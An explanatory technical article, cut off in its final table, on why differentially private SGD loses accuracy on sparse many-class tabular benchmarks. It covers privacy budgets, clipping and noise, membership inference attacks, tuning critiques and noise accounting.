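# Why DP-SGD loses accuracy on high-dimensional tabular data even at large privacy budgets

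## DP-SGD, privacy budgets and sparse tables

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a machine-learning model on personal records while limiting what anyone can learn from the model about any one record. Unlike ordinary training, it caps each record's influence on each model update and adds random noise to the update. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) gave the method its present form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, and most private training of neural networks is now based on it.

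Training with DP-SGD usually makes a model less accurate. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023), a practical guide from Google, argues that with enough data and computation a private model can come close to the accuracy of an ordinary one. This has often worked for images and text, usually with help from models pretrained on public data. It has worked much less well for tables with dozens of classes and hundreds or thousands of yes/no columns, most of them "no" in any given row, such as shopping histories and hospital records. On such tables DP-SGD can lose 10 to 30 percentage points of accuracy, even at large privacy budgets, where the formal guarantee is already weak.

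### The guarantee and its two numbers

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of the training procedure. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under DP-SGD, adding or removing one record can change the probability that the trained model falls in any given set by at most a factor of e^ε, plus or minus δ. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε and δ were both zero, the data would have no effect on the distribution of trained models, so privacy would be perfect but the model would be useless.

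The slack δ covers rare failures of the privacy guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues explain its size with a worst case in which each record, if present, has a probability δ of triggering an output that reveals it with certainty. In a dataset of n records, the expected number of people exposed is then nδ, so δ should be far below 1/n. With 20,000 records and the common choice of δ = 10⁻⁵, the expected number exposed is 0.2.

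(It also matters what a "record" is. If each row is a hospital stay, the guarantee covers a stay, and a patient with four stays in the table gets a weaker promise than a patient with one.)

The parameter ε limits how much an observer can learn from the model about whether a certain record was in the training data. If δ is zero, examining the model can raise the observer's odds that the record was included by at most a factor of e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives this bound for any starting belief. For an observer who starts at 50%, the probability can rise to at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the form given in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025).

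| Budget ε | Factor e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 60 | about 10²⁶ | practically 100% | practically 100% |

At ε = 1, a guess that an observer considers very unlikely remains unlikely. At ε = 8, the bound allows the observer to go from thinking the guess is almost certainly wrong to thinking it is almost certainly right. At ε = 60, the bound guarantees no meaningful protection.

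The middle row understates DP-SGD's protection, though. A DP-SGD run satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and a single pair leaves out most of that information. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference for an image classifier with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If an attacker wrongly flags 10% of non-members as members, that pair alone allows them to identify up to 99.95% of the members, while the full curve limits them to 61%.

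They summarize the curve by one number, μ: the attacker's task is as hard as telling a single draw from a bell curve centred on 0 from a draw from the same bell curve centred on μ. Their classifier has μ = 1.57. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the formula that connects μ to the usual pair, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

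δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At δ = 10⁻⁵, a privacy budget of ε = 1 corresponds to μ = 0.27, and an attacker with a 10% false-alarm rate catches at most about 16% of members. A budget of ε = 60 corresponds to μ of roughly 7.6. If the bell-curve description still holds at this budget, the upper limit on the share of members caught is above 99.99%, even for an attacker with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The worst-case protection that remains at ε = 8 has therefore essentially disappeared by ε = 60.

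Ponomareva and colleagues consider the formal privacy guarantee strong for ε up to 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak to non-existent above 10. Here, a "large" budget means an ε of about 8 or more. Companies do use budgets this large. Google, for example, shipped a Spanish next-word model in its keyboard with ε = 8.9, counted per device.

Budgets like that may be defensible even where the bound looks too weak to be useful, because the bound assumes an attacker who already knows every record but one. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead considers an attacker who knows only a pool of people, a random half of whom are in the data. For some pools, a mechanism with ε = 7.5 limited this attacker to 52.5% success, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The mechanism was simpler than DP-SGD,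 so the figure doesn't carry over to DP-SGD, though the reasoning plausibly does.

### One step of DP-SGD

A neural network is a function with p adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to make the loss, a measure of the network's errors, small. The gradient of the loss is a list of p numbers that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly averages the gradients of a small batch of records and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD takes T such steps with some additions, and each step works as follows.

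1. Sample a batch. Each of the n training records enters independently with probability q = B/n, so the batch has B records on average and a slightly different number each time.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on each record in the batch separately. These are the per-sample gradients.
3. Clip each one: replace g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C is the clipping norm. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction, and a gradient of length 0.4 passes through untouched.
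4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, with a fresh draw for each. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B.
7. Update the parameters by subtracting the result times a learning rate η.

In one line, with θ for the parameters and N(0, σ²C²I) for the noise:

θ ← θ − (η/B) · [ Σ g · min(1, C/‖g‖) + N(0, σ²C²I) ].

DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate of the gradient, even where the gradient is zero for every record in the batch. A small network with 600 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and 100 outputs has 89,828 parameters, so each step draws 89,828 noise values.

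Clipping has to come before the noise because noise hides a record only if it is large compared with the record's effect on the summed gradient. Ordinary training does not limit that effect. A badly misclassified record might have a gradient of length 1,000, which noise of standard deviation 1 would not hide, and no fixed amount of noise would be safe for every possible record. Clipping limits each gradient to length at most C, so adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most C. The noise added to the sum has standard deviation σC. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) shows that, after dividing everything by C, the attacker at best has to distinguish a normal distribution centred on 0 from one centred on 1, both with standard deviation σ. The privacy of a step therefore depends on σ and the probability that the record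 was in the batch, but not on C, even though the noise in the gradient sum is proportional to C.

Other details of DP-SGD also serve to limit each record's influence. Gradients are clipped individually because, if only the batch average were clipped, as engineers often do to stabilize ordinary training, a single very large gradient could still dominate the average. All gradients in a step must also be computed at the same parameters. If one record's gradient updated the model before the next record's was computed, the first record would affect the later gradients too, and C would no longer bound its influence. The random batch size also matters. With batches of exactly B records, swapping one record for another removes one clipped gradient and adds a different one, so the sum can change by as much as 2C, and van Dijk and Nguyen's version of the algorithm doubles the noise to compensate.

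DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, where clipping limits one record's influence to C. Abadi and colleagues also considered training normally and adding noise once, to the finished parameters. But nobody has a tight general bound on how far one record can shift the final parameters of a neural network, and noise sized for the worst case would make the model too inaccurate to be useful. With noise added at each step, privacy loss accumulates over all T steps, and a calculation called a privacy accountant uses σ, q, T and δ to find the ε for the whole run.

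### Membership inference

The observer in the table above is carrying out a membership inference attack, an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training set. This alone can do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, showing that someone's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues carried out the first such attack on machine-learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained "shadow" models on data similar to the target's, recorded how these models responded to records they had and had not been trained on, and trained another classifier to tell the responses apart. The attack works because models are overconfident on their training records. In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2024), Chen and Pattabiraman tested a network on a table of shopping records and found that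 its average confidence was more than 25 percentage points higher on its training records than on new ones. That gap let an attacker identify over 14% of the members while wrongly flagging one in a thousand non-members.

Researchers disagree about how much membership inference threatens people in practice. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that attacks do well mainly against overfitted models, and that members are usually so rare among the people an attacker might suspect that false alarms outnumber correct hits even when the false-alarm rate is low. It concludes that fear of these attacks leads people to give up accuracy needlessly. Jayaraman and colleagues had earlier calculated that at ε = 5, with 100 non-members for every member and a 1% false-alarm rate, even the best attack the guarantee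 allows would be right only about half the time when it identified someone as a member. However, Ponomareva and colleagues note that a better attack may succeed where one has failed, while a DP guarantee also holds against attacks nobody has invented yet. That argument seems right for small ε, but at ε = 60 the guarantee is very weak.

### The three tables

Membership inference is also why a few odd tables became standard tests for DP-SGD. Attacks work better when a model has many classes, so researchers looked for many-class data about people, and Shokri and colleagues had already prepared three such tables.

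Purchase-100 comes from a Kaggle competition about coupon promotions, which released a year of shoppers' transactions. Each of its 600 columns marks whether a customer bought a certain product. Jayaraman and colleagues point out that the choice of the 600 products was arbitrary; when they rebuilt the table from the 600 most frequently bought items, they got around 300,000 customers instead of 197,324. The 100 classes are "purchase styles" that a clustering algorithm found in the records, so the labels are derived from the shopping data, not observed.

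Texas-100 contains hospital discharge records that the Texas health department released for 2006 to 2009. Its columns cover diagnoses, external causes of injury, and facts such as age, sex and length of stay. The task is to predict which of the 100 most common procedures was the patient's main one.

Location-30 records where Foursquare users in Bangkok checked in. It has one column for each of 318 map squares, half a kilometre on a side, and one for each of 128 venue types. Its labels also came from clustering.

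| Table | Records | Binary features | Classes | Training records in typical experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 197,324 | 600 | 100 | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Texas-100 | 67,330 | about 6,170 | 100 | 10,000 to 15,000 |
| Location-30 | 5,010 | 446 | 30 | 1,200 to 1,600 |

Most of the training sets in the last column are small. Shokri and colleagues trained on 10,000 purchase records and left the rest for testing and for the shadow models, and later work also tended to use small training sets. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) used 20,000 purchase records and 10,000 hospital records. Chen and Pattabiraman used 20,000 records for Purchase-100, 15,000 for Texas-100 and 1,500 for Location-30, which is an average of 200, 150 and 50 per class. *RelaxLoss* (2022) is an exception, with 39,465 purchase records. Small training sets are acceptable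 in attack research because they encourage overfitting, which the attacks exploit. They are a handicap for DP-SGD, because dataset size is one of the main factors that determine how much accuracy is lost at a given ε.

"High-dimensional" means that the number of features, d, is large and not small compared with the number of training records. Texas-100 has about 6,170 features and 10,000 to 15,000 training records. Chen and Pattabiraman note that 2⁶¹⁷⁰ different records are possible with this many features, while the full dataset contains 67,330.

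In a sparse table, only a few of the d features, k of them, are non-zero in any one record. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes Purchase-100 as sparse and says that a single customer's pattern of purchases may well be unique. In the news-article collection rcv1, a record has on average 73 non-zero features out of 47,236, according to *Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big Data* (2017). Some columns are also much sparser than others. *Deep Representation for Patient Visits from Electronic Health Records* (2018) turned the hospital database MIMIC-III into about 44,000 features per stay and found that the most common value occurred in 97.2% of stays, while half of the values occurred in only 0.1%. In a training set of 15,000 records, a column that rare would be non-zero in about 15.

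In Chen and Pattabiraman's experiments, DP-SGD at ε = 4 lowered accuracy by 15 to 29 percentage points on the three benchmark tables. A loss that large would be expected at ε = 0.1, where the privacy guarantee hardly allows the model to depend on its data. But the losses persist at budgets of 8 and above, even though the definition then lets a single record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of thousands.

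## How the accuracy loss is measured and how large it is

Researchers measure the accuracy loss from DP-SGD by training the same network twice on the same records, once in the ordinary way and once with clipping and noise. They then test both models on records that neither was trained on. Accuracy is the share of test records that a model classifies correctly, and the ordinary model is the non-private baseline. Researchers can express the difference between the two accuracies in several ways, which can give quite different impressions of the same pair of models.

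### One result, four measures

The most common measure is the accuracy drop, which is baseline accuracy minus private accuracy in percentage points. The relative accuracy loss, which is the accuracy drop divided by baseline accuracy, is more useful for comparing tables of different difficulty. A drop of 15 points is mild if the baseline is 95% and severe if it is 30%. It also helps to know what accuracy a model could get without learning anything, either by guessing at random or by always predicting the most common class.

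These measures can give very different impressions of the same result. Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026), in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, trained a small network on 10,000 hospital stays from Texas-100. The ordinary model got 53% of the test stays right, and a DP-SGD model with ε = 1 got 21% right. That is a drop of 32 points, or a relative loss of 60%. But a random guess among the 100 procedures is right only 1% of the time, so the private model is also 21 times better than chance, which makes it sound fairly good.

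The DP-SGD model's accuracy could look different again when compared with that of always predicting the most common class. Suppose, for illustration, that one procedure accounted for 20% of all stays. A model that predicted this procedure for every patient would score 20%, almost the same as the DP-SGD model, without using any information about the patient. Balanced accuracy makes such a model easy to detect. It is the average of the accuracies within each class, so a class with 50 records counts as much as a class with 5,000. A model that always predicts the same procedure is right for all of one class and none of the other 99, so its balanced accuracy is 1%.

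The headline figures in Kuehne-Schlinkert and the two older papers discussed below are plain accuracies, which can't be used to tell whether a private model still recognizes most procedures with modest accuracy or a few common ones well. This matters on Texas-100 because there is no reason to expect its 100 procedures to be equally common.

A model that uses its input can easily exceed 1% accuracy. To check a defence in which one network learns from another's answers, Chen and Pattabiraman trained networks on rows of random zeros and ones instead of hospital stays. Those networks still reached between 5.8% and 14.8% accuracy on Texas-100. By comparison, a model with 21% accuracy seems to have learned only a little.

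### Losses at budgets of 1, 4 and 8

Two papers, from 2021 and 2023, measured the loss on the standard tables at ε = 4. Both propose other defences against membership inference and include DP-SGD for comparison. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) introduced SELENA, which trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data and then trains a final network on their predictions. For each record, it uses only the predictions of networks that were not trained on that record. The paper took its split between training and test records from an earlier defence paper by Nasr and colleagues.

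Tang and colleagues tuned DP-SGD at ε = 4 by varying the noise multiplier in steps of 0.2, from 1 to 3 on Purchase-100 and from 1 to 2 on Texas-100, and reported the best accuracy. At a fixed budget, more noise per step allows more steps, so they were searching for the best balance between the two. They described no other tuning of DP-SGD.

Chen and Pattabiraman used the same budget when they tested their defence, HAMP, which trains a network to be less confident in its answers. They reported one DP-SGD setting for each table. Kuehne-Schlinkert's test, from October 2026, is a side experiment in a paper on federated learning, where several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. Kuehne-Schlinkert trained the DP-SGD models on a single pooled dataset, however, trying three learning rates and two training lengths. The paper reports the best combination for each budget,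 averaged over three runs (two for the baseline).

In the table below, an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Experiment | Training records | Network | DP-SGD settings | ε | Baseline and private accuracy | Drop in points (relative loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, Purchase-100 | Nasr and colleagues' split | Layers of 1,024, 512, 256 and 100 units | Best σ from 1 to 3 | 4 | 83.2%, 56.0% | 27.2 (33%) |
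| Tang and colleagues, Texas-100 | Nasr and colleagues' split | Same layers | Best σ from 1 to 2 | 4 | 52.3%, 39.1% | 13.2 (25%) |
| Chen and Pattabiraman, Purchase-100 | 20,000 | Fully connected | σ = 1.7, C = 1, 200 epochs | 4 | 80.85%, 54.05% | 26.8 (33%) |
| Chen and Pattabiraman, Location-30 | 1,500 | Fully connected | σ = 2.91, C = 3, 50 epochs | 4 | 57.40%, 28.00% | 29.4 (51%) |
| Chen and Pattabiraman, Texas-100 | 15,000 | Fully connected | σ = 1.44, C = 1, 200 epochs | 4 | 54.80%, 39.47% | 15.3 (28%) |
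| Kuehne-Schlinkert, Texas-100 | 10,000 | Hidden layers of 256 and 128 units | Best of 3 learning rates and 2 training lengths, C = 1 | 8 | 53%, 42% | 11 (21%) |
| Kuehne-Schlinkert, Texas-100 | 10,000 | Same layers | Same search | 1 | 53%, 21% | 32 (60%) |

(Tang and colleagues put the Purchase-100 drop at 27.5 points in their text, but the accuracies they report give 27.2.)

At ε = 4, the two papers' private accuracies differ by 2 points on Purchase-100 and by less than half a point on Texas-100, although the papers used different software and settings. The loss is therefore unlikely to come from a programming error or one unlucky run.

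The number of features alone doesn't determine how large the loss is. Texas-100 has ten times as many columns as Purchase-100, yet its accuracy drops only about half as much, partly because Texas-100 is harder and its baseline has less accuracy to lose. The relative losses are closer, but Texas-100 still loses less, at 25% to 28% against 33% for Purchase-100. The largest relative loss is on Location-30, which has the fewest features of the three tables and by far the fewest records. Chen and Pattabiraman also held back a fifth of its 1,500 training records to choose between models, leaving about 1,200, or 40 per class. This result is consistent with dataset size being important, although one table is weak evidence.

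Texas-100 also gives a rough picture of how the loss changes with the budget, though the experiments differ in network and training size. Private accuracy is 21% at ε = 1, about 39% at ε = 4 and 42% at ε = 8, so most of the improvement comes before ε = 4. Even at ε = 8, where the formal guarantee is already loose, private accuracy is a fifth lower than the baseline's.

DP-SGD models also do badly on their own training records. On Location-30, Chen and Pattabiraman's ordinary network classified 99.6% of its training records and 57.4% of new records correctly, a gap typical of a network that has memorized its data. Their DP-SGD network classified 36.4% of its training records and 28.0% of new ones correctly. DP-SGD lowered training accuracy from 99.4% to 61.1% on Purchase-100 and from 76.8% to 43.1% on Texas-100.

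The gap between training and test accuracy shrank on all three tables because training accuracy fell even further than test accuracy. On Texas-100 the gap went from 22 points to less than 4, as one would hope from a defence against membership inference. So the private models lose accuracy because clipping and noise keep them from fitting the training data, not because they fit it and then fail to generalize.

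Other defences reduce accuracy much less on the same tables. In Chen and Pattabiraman's experiments, SELENA lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 4.4 points and HAMP by at most 1.1. Neither has a formal guarantee like DP-SGD's.

### How much depends on the baseline

An accuracy drop is the difference in accuracy between a non-private model and a private one, so it depends on how well researchers tune each. Tang and colleagues trained ordinary Texas-100 models with six network designs, varying the depth, width and activation function (the non-linear function each unit applies). Test accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.5%. Their private model reached 39.1%, so the drop could be anywhere from 8 to 16 points, depending on which network served as the baseline. A fair comparison would also change the private network, and its accuracy might move in the same direction, but the range shows how much a reported drop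 can depend on a choice unrelated to privacy.

The baselines in the table are probably too low, which would make the accuracy loss from DP-SGD look smaller than it is. Chen and Pattabiraman also tried label smoothing, a standard technique that trains a network to assign slightly less than 100% probability to the correct class. It raised the non-private model's accuracy from 80.85% to 85.60% on Purchase-100 and by 1.5 points on Texas-100. Against the higher Purchase-100 baseline, DP-SGD loses 31.6 points instead of 26.8. A badly tuned DP-SGD model would instead make the loss look too large.

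### Whether weak tuning explains the loss

The more common complaint is that researchers tune DP-SGD badly. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that papers proposing new defences compare them with a weak version of DP-SGD. They object that most of these papers use the original 2016 algorithm without later improvements, and run it at privacy budgets of about 4 to 8, where accuracy is low, even though the proposed defences offer no formal guarantee. If a guarantee isn't required, they argue, DP-SGD should also be tested without one, with its noise reduced until it is about as accurate as the other defences.

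Their criticism applies to the results at ε = 4, since SELENA and HAMP are among the five defences they re-examined. They ran all their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. None of the original papers for the five defences had compared them with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Chen and Pattabiraman had left DP-SGD out of their image experiments because it lost too much accuracy.

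Aerni and colleagues tuned one DP-SGD model to reach at least 88% accuracy with as little leakage as possible, and another to reach 91%. The first had an ε above 3,000 and the second an ε above 10⁸, so neither had a meaningful privacy guarantee. They then attacked these models and the five rival defences in the same way. For each defence, they picked 500 records that would be easy to expose, such as mislabelled photographs, and trained 64 models, each on a random half of those records. They measured how many training records the attack identified while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the records left out of training. HAMP leaked ten times as much as the 88% DP-SGD model and was slightly less accurate. Every rival about as accurate as the 91% model leaked at least 5.5 times as much.

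They focused on exposed records because averages can hide them. On ordinary CIFAR-10 models, the attack identified 4% of members on average at that false-alarm rate, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time for the most vulnerable photograph.

This is a strong argument about how to rank defences, but it is less relevant to how much accuracy DP-SGD loses at a budget of 4 or 8. Aerni and colleagues say that high accuracy on CIFAR-10 is out of reach with guarantees of that strength, at least with the techniques of 2024 and without public data. They object to judging DP-SGD at such a budget when the defences it is compared with have no guarantee, but they accept that the loss there is real.

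Weak tuning could still account for part of DP-SGD's accuracy loss on tabular data, and results for another defence, adversarial regularization, show how large such an effect can be. This method trains a classifier and an attacker against each other. In the three papers that tested several defences on Purchase-100, it lowered accuracy by 4.7 points (Tang and colleagues), 5.1 points (Chen and Pattabiraman) and 54 points (*MIST*, by Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2023). Li and colleagues warn that the method needs very careful tuning. The 54-point loss is therefore weak evidence of how well the method can perform, and in principle the same could be true of DP-SGD's 27-point loss.

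The 2026 result on Texas-100 is the best evidence in these papers that poor tuning doesn't explain the accuracy loss, or at least not all of it. Kuehne-Schlinkert tried six combinations of learning rate and training length, used a smaller network and allowed twice the privacy budget, and DP-SGD still lost 11 points at ε = 8. The search was modest and used a single clipping norm, so a more thorough one would probably recover a few more points. But tuning could explain the whole loss only if this search missed settings that would recover all 11 points.

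Some of the improvements that Aerni and colleagues relied on are also hard to transfer to tables. They used a network designed for images and trained their DP-SGD models on several altered copies of each photograph. A photograph of a truck still shows a truck after it is shifted or mirrored, but there is no equally safe way to alter a shopping record, because changing a 0 to a 1 adds a purchase that never happened. Other parts of their method, such as averaging the network's parameters over the course of training, don't depend on the data being images.

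### DP-SGD at baseline accuracy on tables

Li and colleagues had already made the kind of comparison that Aerni and colleagues call for, on tabular data. They tuned DP-SGD until it was about as accurate as the ordinary model, at a privacy budget they describe as "huge". They used 40,000 training records for Purchase-100 and Texas-100, and 4,000 for Location-30. Their own defence, MIST, trains several copies of a network on different parts of the data. It penalizes each copy when its outputs on its own training records differ from those of copies not trained on those records, and then averages the copies.

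The table below gives the AUC of two attacks, which is the probability that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The loss attack scores a record only by how well the model fits it. LiRA, which is stronger in most settings, compares the target model with shadow models trained with and without the record.

| Data | Training method | Test accuracy | AUC, loss attack | AUC, LiRA |
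|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | Ordinary | 90.2% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Purchase-100 | DP-SGD | 90.0% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Purchase-100 | MIST | 89.4% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Texas-100 | Ordinary | 56.8% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Texas-100 | DP-SGD | 56.0% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Texas-100 | MIST | 56.4% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Location-30 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Location-30 | DP-SGD | 71.1% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Location-30 | MIST | 71.6% | 0.71 | 0.73 |

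(Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues give 56.8% for DP-SGD on Texas-100. Either way, it is within a point of the baseline.)

DP-SGD can therefore learn all three tables almost as well as ordinary training if the budget is large enough. Sparse binary columns and 100 classes don't prevent this. The "collapse" happens at budgets of 1, 4 or 8, and even there the models keep 40% to 80% of the baseline's accuracy.

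These results don't reproduce the other half of Aerni and colleagues' finding, that DP-SGD protects better than its rivals even without a meaningful guarantee. On Purchase-100, LiRA and the loss attack both worked as well on the DP-SGD model as on the ordinary one. On Texas-100 and Location-30, DP-SGD weakened LiRA slightly and had no effect on the loss attack. MIST protected better than DP-SGD on all three datasets at similar accuracy.

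This isn't a clear refutation, for two reasons. First, an AUC is an average over all records, and Aerni and colleagues distrust such averages. Li and colleagues also reported how many members the attacks identified at a very low false-alarm rate, but their text and tables give different figures for Texas-100, so those figures can't settle the question. Second, Li and colleagues required DP-SGD to match the baseline's accuracy almost exactly, which may have left room for hardly any noise, whereas Aerni and colleagues set a minimum accuracy and looked for the most private model that met it. Chen and Pattabiraman's result on Purchase-100 is closer to that of Aerni and colleagues. Clipping at C = 10 without any noise reduced the share of members that the best attack identified from 14.4% to 3.9%, while lowering accuracy by less than a point. With HAMP, however, the same attack identified only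 0.4%.

On tabular data, the evidence indicates that DP-SGD can match the baseline's accuracy if we give up its privacy guarantee. It is still unclear whether DP-SGD then protects people better than other defences, as Aerni and colleagues claim it does for images. The obvious test is to repeat their attack on Purchase-100 or Texas-100, with records chosen to be easy to expose.

### Stated budgets and measured leakage

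Kuehne-Schlinkert measured both accuracy and protection on Texas-100, testing protection with an attack based on the model's loss. The attack's AUC was 0.79 against the model trained without privacy, 0.55 at ε = 8 and 0.52 at ε = 1. Going from no privacy to ε = 8 lowered accuracy by 11 points and removed most of the attacker's advantage. Going from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowered accuracy by another 21 points but reduced the AUC by only 0.03. Someone concerned only with this attack would therefore choose ε = 8, or perhaps an even larger budget.

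The formal guarantee allows far more leakage than this attack found. Under the bell-curve description of DP-SGD, the highest possible AUC is Φ(μ/√2), where μ measures how far apart the two curves are. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this limit is a little under 0.9 for ε = 8 and about 0.58 for ε = 1. The attack's AUC on the ordinary model, which has no privacy protection, was 0.79. That is below the limit for ε = 8, so this attack alone could not rule out that the model was trained with a budget of 8.

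On Purchase-100, Tang and colleagues tested their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. The best attack was right 67.3% of the time against the ordinary model, and the best attack using a single query per record was right 52.8% of the time against the DP-SGD model at ε = 4. Under the bell-curve description, again with δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit on attack accuracy for ε = 4 is about 68%, so here too the ordinary model is just inside the limit.

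Auditing reverses the calculation by finding the budget that would allow exactly the leakage an attack achieves, which gives a lower bound on the true ε. In Chen and Pattabiraman's experiments on Purchase-100, the best attack on the DP-SGD model identified 0.26% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. At the same false-positive rate, the guarantee at ε = 4 would have allowed about 1.5%. A rate of 0.26% corresponds to an ε of about 1.1, roughly a quarter of the stated budget.

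The same calculation gives an ε of about 10 for the ordinary Purchase-100 model, where the best attack caught 14.4% of members. That model has no privacy guarantee, so its true ε could be far larger than 10. Because the calculation may underestimate ε by that much, a result of 1.1 for a stated budget of 4 doesn't show that the budget is far too pessimistic or that most of the accuracy loss is unnecessary.

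The gap has several causes. The attackers in these experiments saw only the finished model, while the standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the noisy update at every step. If the intermediate models stay secret, the guarantee may be more conservative than necessary. The experiments also averaged over ordinary records, while the guarantee has to hold for the most exposed record in any dataset. Stronger attacks may also be possible.

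A stricter audit would target the most exposed records, but it takes a lot of computation. Aerni and colleagues note that researchers have to train thousands of models to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for one particular record. They used 20,000 models for their record-by-record analysis of CIFAR-10. Elsewhere, they reduced the computation by testing 500 exposed records at once on 64 models.

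## How a privacy budget is turned into noise

The privacy budget affects accuracy through the noise multiplier σ it permits, and at large budgets σ falls slowly as the budget grows. When Chen and Pattabiraman trained models on Purchase-100 with DP-SGD, increasing the budget almost sixfold, from 10.9 to 62.5, only reduced σ from 0.9 to 0.5. How quickly σ falls depends on the number of steps, the sampling rate and the privacy accountant.

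### One noisy release

In the simplest case, training takes a single step that uses every record. The attacker then has to tell apart two bell curves, centred on 0 and 1, that are 1/σ standard deviations apart, so μ = 1/σ.

The exact formula for δ, given earlier, subtracts a second term from Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2). Dropping that second term leaves δ ≈ Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2). Let z be the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability δ, which is 4.26 for δ = 10⁻⁵. Then −ε/μ + μ/2 = −z, and so

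ε ≈ μ²/2 + μz.

This slightly overstates ε. For μ = 1 it gives 4.8, while the exact formula gives 4.4.

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how many times more likely that output is with the record than without it. When the record is present, the loss has mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. The two terms are therefore the mean loss and z standard deviations, and the budget has to be at least their sum.

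When the noise is large, μ is small and the bad-luck term μz dominates, so ε is roughly z/σ and doubling the budget halves the noise. When the noise is small, the average loss dominates and ε is roughly 1/(2σ²), so halving the noise takes four times the budget. The two terms are equal at an ε of about 73, so budgets between 8 and 60 lie in the transition between the two rules.

| Budget ε (δ = 10⁻⁵) | σ needed for one release | σ if noise fell in proportion to 1/ε |
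|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.0037 |

At ε = 60, a single release needs about twice as much noise as it would if noise were inversely proportional to ε. This only partly explains why σ barely halved on Purchase-100 as ε rose from 10.9 to 62.5. Random sampling explains much of the rest.

### Many steps on random batches

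DP-SGD makes T noisy releases. In the bell-curve description, their total μ is the square root of the sum of their squared μ's. If every record took part in every step, the total would be √T/σ. With T = 1,000 and σ = 1, that is 31.6, which corresponds to an ε above 600.

Random batches bring this down enormously. If each record joins a batch with probability q = 0.05, it takes part in about 50 of the 1,000 steps, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. For this case Jayaraman and colleagues use the approximation

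μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

μ comes from the ratio between an output's probability with the record in the batch and its probability without it. When the record is absent, this ratio has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1. Sampling mixes the two cases, which multiplies the ratio's distance from 1 by q and its variance by q². The variances add up over T steps. The sum of these many small independent effects is close to a bell curve with standard deviation μ.

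When σ is well above 1, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so the formula becomes q√T/σ and sampling gives the full factor-of-q benefit. As σ falls below 1, e^(1/σ²) − 1 grows much faster than 1/σ². At σ = 0.5, for example, it is 53.6, while 1/σ² is only 4.

At σ = 2, a record shifts the output of a step by half a standard deviation, so an attacker can't easily tell whether the step used it. At σ = 0.1, the shift is ten standard deviations, and the attacker can identify almost every step that used the record. Sampling still reduces the number of those steps, but it no longer hides which ones they are.

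The table shows this calculation for q = 0.05, T = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. These settings could describe, for example, 50 passes through 20,000 records in batches of 1,000. The last column is a check using Rényi accounting, which is explained below.

| σ | 1/σ² | e^(1/σ²) − 1 | μ | ε from the approximation | ε from Rényi accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.72 | 2.07 | 10.4 | 13 |
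| 0.5 | 4 | 53.6 | 11.6 | 116 | 67 |

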